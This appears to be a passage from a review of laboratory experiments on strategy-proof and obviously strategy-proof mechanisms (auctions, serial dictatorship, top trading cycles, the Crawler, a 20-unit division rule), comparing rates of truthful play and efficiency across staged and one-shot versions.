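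Other experiments show that asking about one price at a time is not enough to get honest bids. Harstad gave bidders a list of prices, had them mark each as acceptable or not, and used the highest acceptable price as a sealed bid. The bids were too low and varied widely. Explaining the rule differently does not seem to help either. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas told bidders in a sealed auction that their rivals' bids set a price and that their own bid only decides whether they buy at that price. With five bidders, this description did not make honest bidding more common, although a similar description did make honest voting more common in a vote that elects the median.

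Some auction results fit obvious dominance. According to Zhang, people in sealed second-price auctions change their bids sharply when experimenters alter the payoffs from dishonest bids, while people in clock auctions hardly respond to similar changes. We would expect this if clock bidders recognise the honest action without calculating how much a mistake would cost.

### Ranking prizes and picking them

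Li also tested serial dictatorship, in which people receive prizes in order of priority. The same 144 students, in new groups of four, divided four money prizes worth between nothing and $1.25. In half of the groups, everyone submitted a ranking of the prizes and a computer assigned them. In the other half, people took turns picking from the remaining prizes. Since the prizes were all money, an honest ranking put the larger sums first.

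When people submitted rankings, 36 per cent of games ended in a different outcome from the one honest play would have produced, compared with 7 per cent when they picked in turn. The total prize money was fixed in every game, so the wish to make others pay more, which might explain some overbidding in auctions, cannot easily explain this difference.

Many dishonest rankings did not change the outcome. The person with the lowest priority, for instance, gets the last remaining prize whatever she writes. In the ranking version, 29 per cent of submitted lists contained an error. If errors were independent, about three-quarters of games would contain at least one, twice the share that ended in the wrong outcome.

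Bó and Hakimov (2024) added an intermediate version to such a comparison, their pick-an-object procedure, in which people may lose what they have picked. They tested it with serial dictatorship and with top trading cycles. As Zhang reports, the rates of truthful play were:

| Rule | Ranking | Pick-an-object | Obviously strategy-proof version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |
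| Top trading cycles, where an obviously strategy-proof version exists | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Top trading cycles, where none exists | 35% | 55% | – |

The increase from 72 to 75 per cent is not significant, but both increases from ranking to pick-an-object under top trading cycles are significant. Under serial dictatorship, people still received better objects in the pick-an-object version than with rankings. The obviously strategy-proof versions then made people more truthful, but people did not receive better objects.

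The cost of mistakes may explain part of this. When people pick in turn and keep what they pick, every dishonest pick reduces their earnings. When they submit a ranking or make provisional picks, many dishonest choices have no consequences. A higher rate of truthful play may therefore mean that people recognise the honest action more easily, or only that they take more care when a mistake is certain to cost them money.

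### Giving up dominance for openness

Some experiments suggest that organisers should show people more of each other's moves, even when this means honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Kagel and Levin (2009) compared a sealed-bid Vickrey auction for several identical items with two versions of Ausubel's clock auction, one that hid when rivals reduced their demand and one that showed it. Zhang reports that people bid closest to their values in the version that showed these reductions, the only one of the three auctions where honesty was an ex post equilibrium but not a dominant strategy.

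Kagel and Levin concluded that a more transparent mechanism with a weaker theoretical guarantee may bring an organiser closer to the intended outcome. Nagel and Saitto developed as-if dominance partly to explain such results. They argue that the extra information can help people see which actions are bad.

Similar evidence comes from deferred acceptance, where students usually submit a ranking but can also apply step by step, to one school at a time. Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026), in *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler*, describe an experiment by Bó and Hakimov (2020) that compared the usual version with two stepwise ones. Students learned only about their own rejections in one stepwise version, and were also told the admission cutoffs after each step in the other. Both stepwise versions led to more stable matches than the usual one, and more students applied to their favourite remaining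 school at each step, although this is not a dominant strategy in either.

Most of the gain came from applying step by step, and the cutoffs added less. Bó and Hakimov's explanation is that a student who departs from the honest plan to get a better result soon learns that this has not worked, and can return to the plan in the same round. Staging can thus improve the final match even if students do not understand at first why honesty is best.

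Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz (2019) compared one-shot and staged deferred acceptance in a school choice experiment. Nagel and Saitto also count this experiment among those in which openness improved results. But when Echenique, Wilson and Yariv (2016) tested a staged version of deferred acceptance, participants often skipped potential partners, and only about half of the final matches were stable.

### Four ways to divide twenty units

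Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, held the uniform rule fixed and varied the tree. Two people divide 20 units, and each earns 20 minus the distance between her share and her favourite amount. If one wants 13 units and the other 3, the rule gives them 13 and 7. If both want less than 10, or both want more, each gets 10. The 160 participants, students at Texas A&M University, played twelve rounds of one of four versions:

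- Direct: both report a favourite amount at the same time.
- Sequential: the second person sees the first person's report before making her own.
- Step by step: both start with 10 units and ask for 9, 10 or 11. If one wants more and the other less, units change hands one at a time until somebody stops.
- Live feedback: both can change their reports until time runs out, and each sees the partner's current choice and what she would get for every possible report of her own.

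In the step-by-step version, honesty is obviously dominant, and a participant only has to plan one move ahead to see this. In the sequential version, the first person to move has no dominant strategy. Brown and colleagues treat the live-feedback version as equivalent to the direct version because only the final reports count. But honesty is dominant only for the final report, since a partner could react to what a person displays earlier.

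| Version | Participants | Pairs that reached the rule's outcome | Honest plans | Best replies to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 52 | 48.7% | 35.3% | 71.3% |
| Sequential, first person | 38 in both roles | 53.9% | 34.6% | 60.5% |
| Sequential, second person | | | 36.8% | 85.5% |
| Step by step | 46 | 43.8% | 45.7% | 62.0% |
| Live feedback | 24 | 73.6% | 50.3% | 87.5% |

The step-by-step version produced more honest plans than the direct one, but it did not reach the right outcome more often. The gap in honesty was larger when measured by single moves, 67.8 per cent of which were honest. But participants had only two or three options at each step, compared with 21 possible reports in the direct version, so they were much more likely to be honest by chance.

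Mistakes accumulate over many steps. If the favourite amounts are 4 and 16, both people have to move in the right direction six times. Even if each person chose correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently at each step, they would reach the right outcome in only 54 per cent of rounds. In the experiment, pairs with these amounts reached it in 19.6 per cent of rounds, compared with 26.9 per cent in the direct version and 58.3 per cent with live feedback.

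Errors were concentrated in the first request and at the point where people reached their favourite amounts. Only 56.5 per cent of first requests were honest, and only 61 per cent of people stopped on reaching their favourite amounts. While moving towards those amounts, people continued more than 90 per cent of the time.

In the direct version, fewer misreports hurt the person who makes them. If the favourite amounts are 3 and 4, any two reports of 10 or less give each person 10. If they are 13 and 3, and the first person is honest, the second can report anything from 0 to 7 without changing the result. Participants also knew each other's favourite amounts, unlike the bidders in Li's auctions, so they could often find a good reply without being honest.

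The second person in the sequential version faced no uncertainty, because the partner's final report was already on the screen. Most gave a best reply, but they were hardly more honest than people in the direct version, because several reports were usually equally good and they had no reason to choose the honest one. With live feedback, the partner's report kept changing, so participants could learn by observation that honesty was always safe. In 73 per cent of cases, the honest report was the only one that would have been optimal against everything the partner had displayed during the round, compared with 13 per cent for the second person in the sequential version.

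Only 24 people, in two sessions, used live feedback, so its success needs confirmation. Brown and colleagues ran the step-by-step sessions in 2021 and all the others in 2017, so differences between the two groups of students may have affected the comparison.

### Two trading rules in two forms

An obviously strategy-proof version did better in an experiment by Chernulich and colleagues at the University of Osaka. Five people with single-peaked preferences each owned one of five objects ordered along a line, such as offices ordered by size. The experimenters compared top trading cycles with the Crawler, another strategy-proof rule, in which people swap with their neighbours along the line.

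In the static version of each rule, people submitted a ranking. In the gradual version of top trading cycles, they first chose any of the five objects, and if somebody else received it, they chose again from the nearest remaining objects. In the gradual Crawler, they decided whether to keep their object or try to swap it for the next one along the line. After each swap, they could stop or continue in the same direction. Only the gradual Crawler makes honesty obviously dominant.

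Fifty people played each version for 20 rounds. The experimenters chose preferences for which all four versions lead to the same allocation if everyone is honest. They gave points for how highly people ranked the objects they received, and measured efficiency as a percentage of the points people would have had if everyone had been honest.

| Version | Efficiency | Honest first choice | Honest throughout |
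|---|---|---|---|
| Static top trading cycles | 86.3% | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| Gradual top trading cycles | 80.5% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Static Crawler | 81.0% | 55.1% | 49.4% |
| Gradual Crawler | 93.3% | 94.2% | 62.6% |

Staging raised efficiency for the Crawler and lowered it for top trading cycles. But each version was run in only two sessions. When Chernulich and colleagues accounted for similarities between people in the same session, the gradual Crawler's lead over static top trading cycles was no longer statistically significant. Its lead over the other two versions was more robust.

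The rate of honest first choices in the gradual Crawler was high partly because people had few options. A person at the end of the line has two options and anyone else has three, so random choices would be honest about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in gradual top trading cycles. About a third of the people who started honestly in the gradual Crawler made a dishonest choice later, yet this version was the most efficient. In gradual top trading cycles, everyone who started honestly remained honest.

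Participants submitted the same kind of ranking in both static versions, and honesty was a dominant strategy in both. Even so, honest first choices were 14 percentage points more common under top trading cycles. The game trees were identical, so the difference must come from the rules participants read about or from chance differences between sessions.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why staged versions sometimes help: obvious dominance, feedback, local comparisons, and fewer cases to think through. Most experiments change several of these at once. A live clock, the gradual Crawler and the step-by-step division all make honesty obviously dominant and also involve comparing neighbouring options, so their results cannot show which of the two helps. The disappointing outcomes of the step-by-step division are equally evidence against both.

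The clearest test of obvious dominance compares a passive clock with a live clock, both without departures, because the two differ only in when people bid. The result suggests that obviousness mainly helps beginners. Moving from pick-an-object procedures to obviously strategy-proof ones also adds obviousness while people still choose one object at a time. The effect on truthful play was large, but the move also changed how much people lose by making a mistake.

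Feedback alone cannot explain the results. In both gradual versions in Osaka, people learned when somebody else had received the object they wanted, yet one of these versions was the most efficient of the four and the other the least. What people can learn from feedback seems to matter more than whether they get any. Participants who learn that an object is gone still don't know whether another choice would have been better, whereas participants in the division experiment could see the result of every possible report in the live feedback.

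The number of cases does not predict the Osaka results either. Chernulich and colleagues applied Nagel and Saitto's measure of how much reasoning about cases a mechanism requires. Both static versions score 15 and both gradual versions score 5, so the measure cannot explain why the two gradual versions performed so differently. The estimates from the Berlin auctions are consistent with this, since bidders did not seem to reassess their chances of winning as the price rose, even on a live clock.

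Participants in the Berlin experiment saw a passive clock only after they had bid, so the effect of local comparisons remains hard to separate from learning. Li excluded learning from earlier rounds by having 404 people play serial dictatorship only once, for prizes of up to $15. When people submitted rankings, 40 per cent of games failed to produce the outcome that honest play would have, compared with 8 per cent when people picked in turn. Obvious dominance and local comparisons can each explain this difference.

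Zhang proposes two further auction experiments. One would play out sealed bids for several items on a passive version of Ausubel's clock, to test the effect of the display without live bidding. The other would compare Ausubel's auction with a clock auction in which bidders decide on one unit at a time. Honest bidding is not obviously dominant in either auction for someone who wants two or more units, so if people bid more honestly when deciding on single units, obvious dominance could not explain it.
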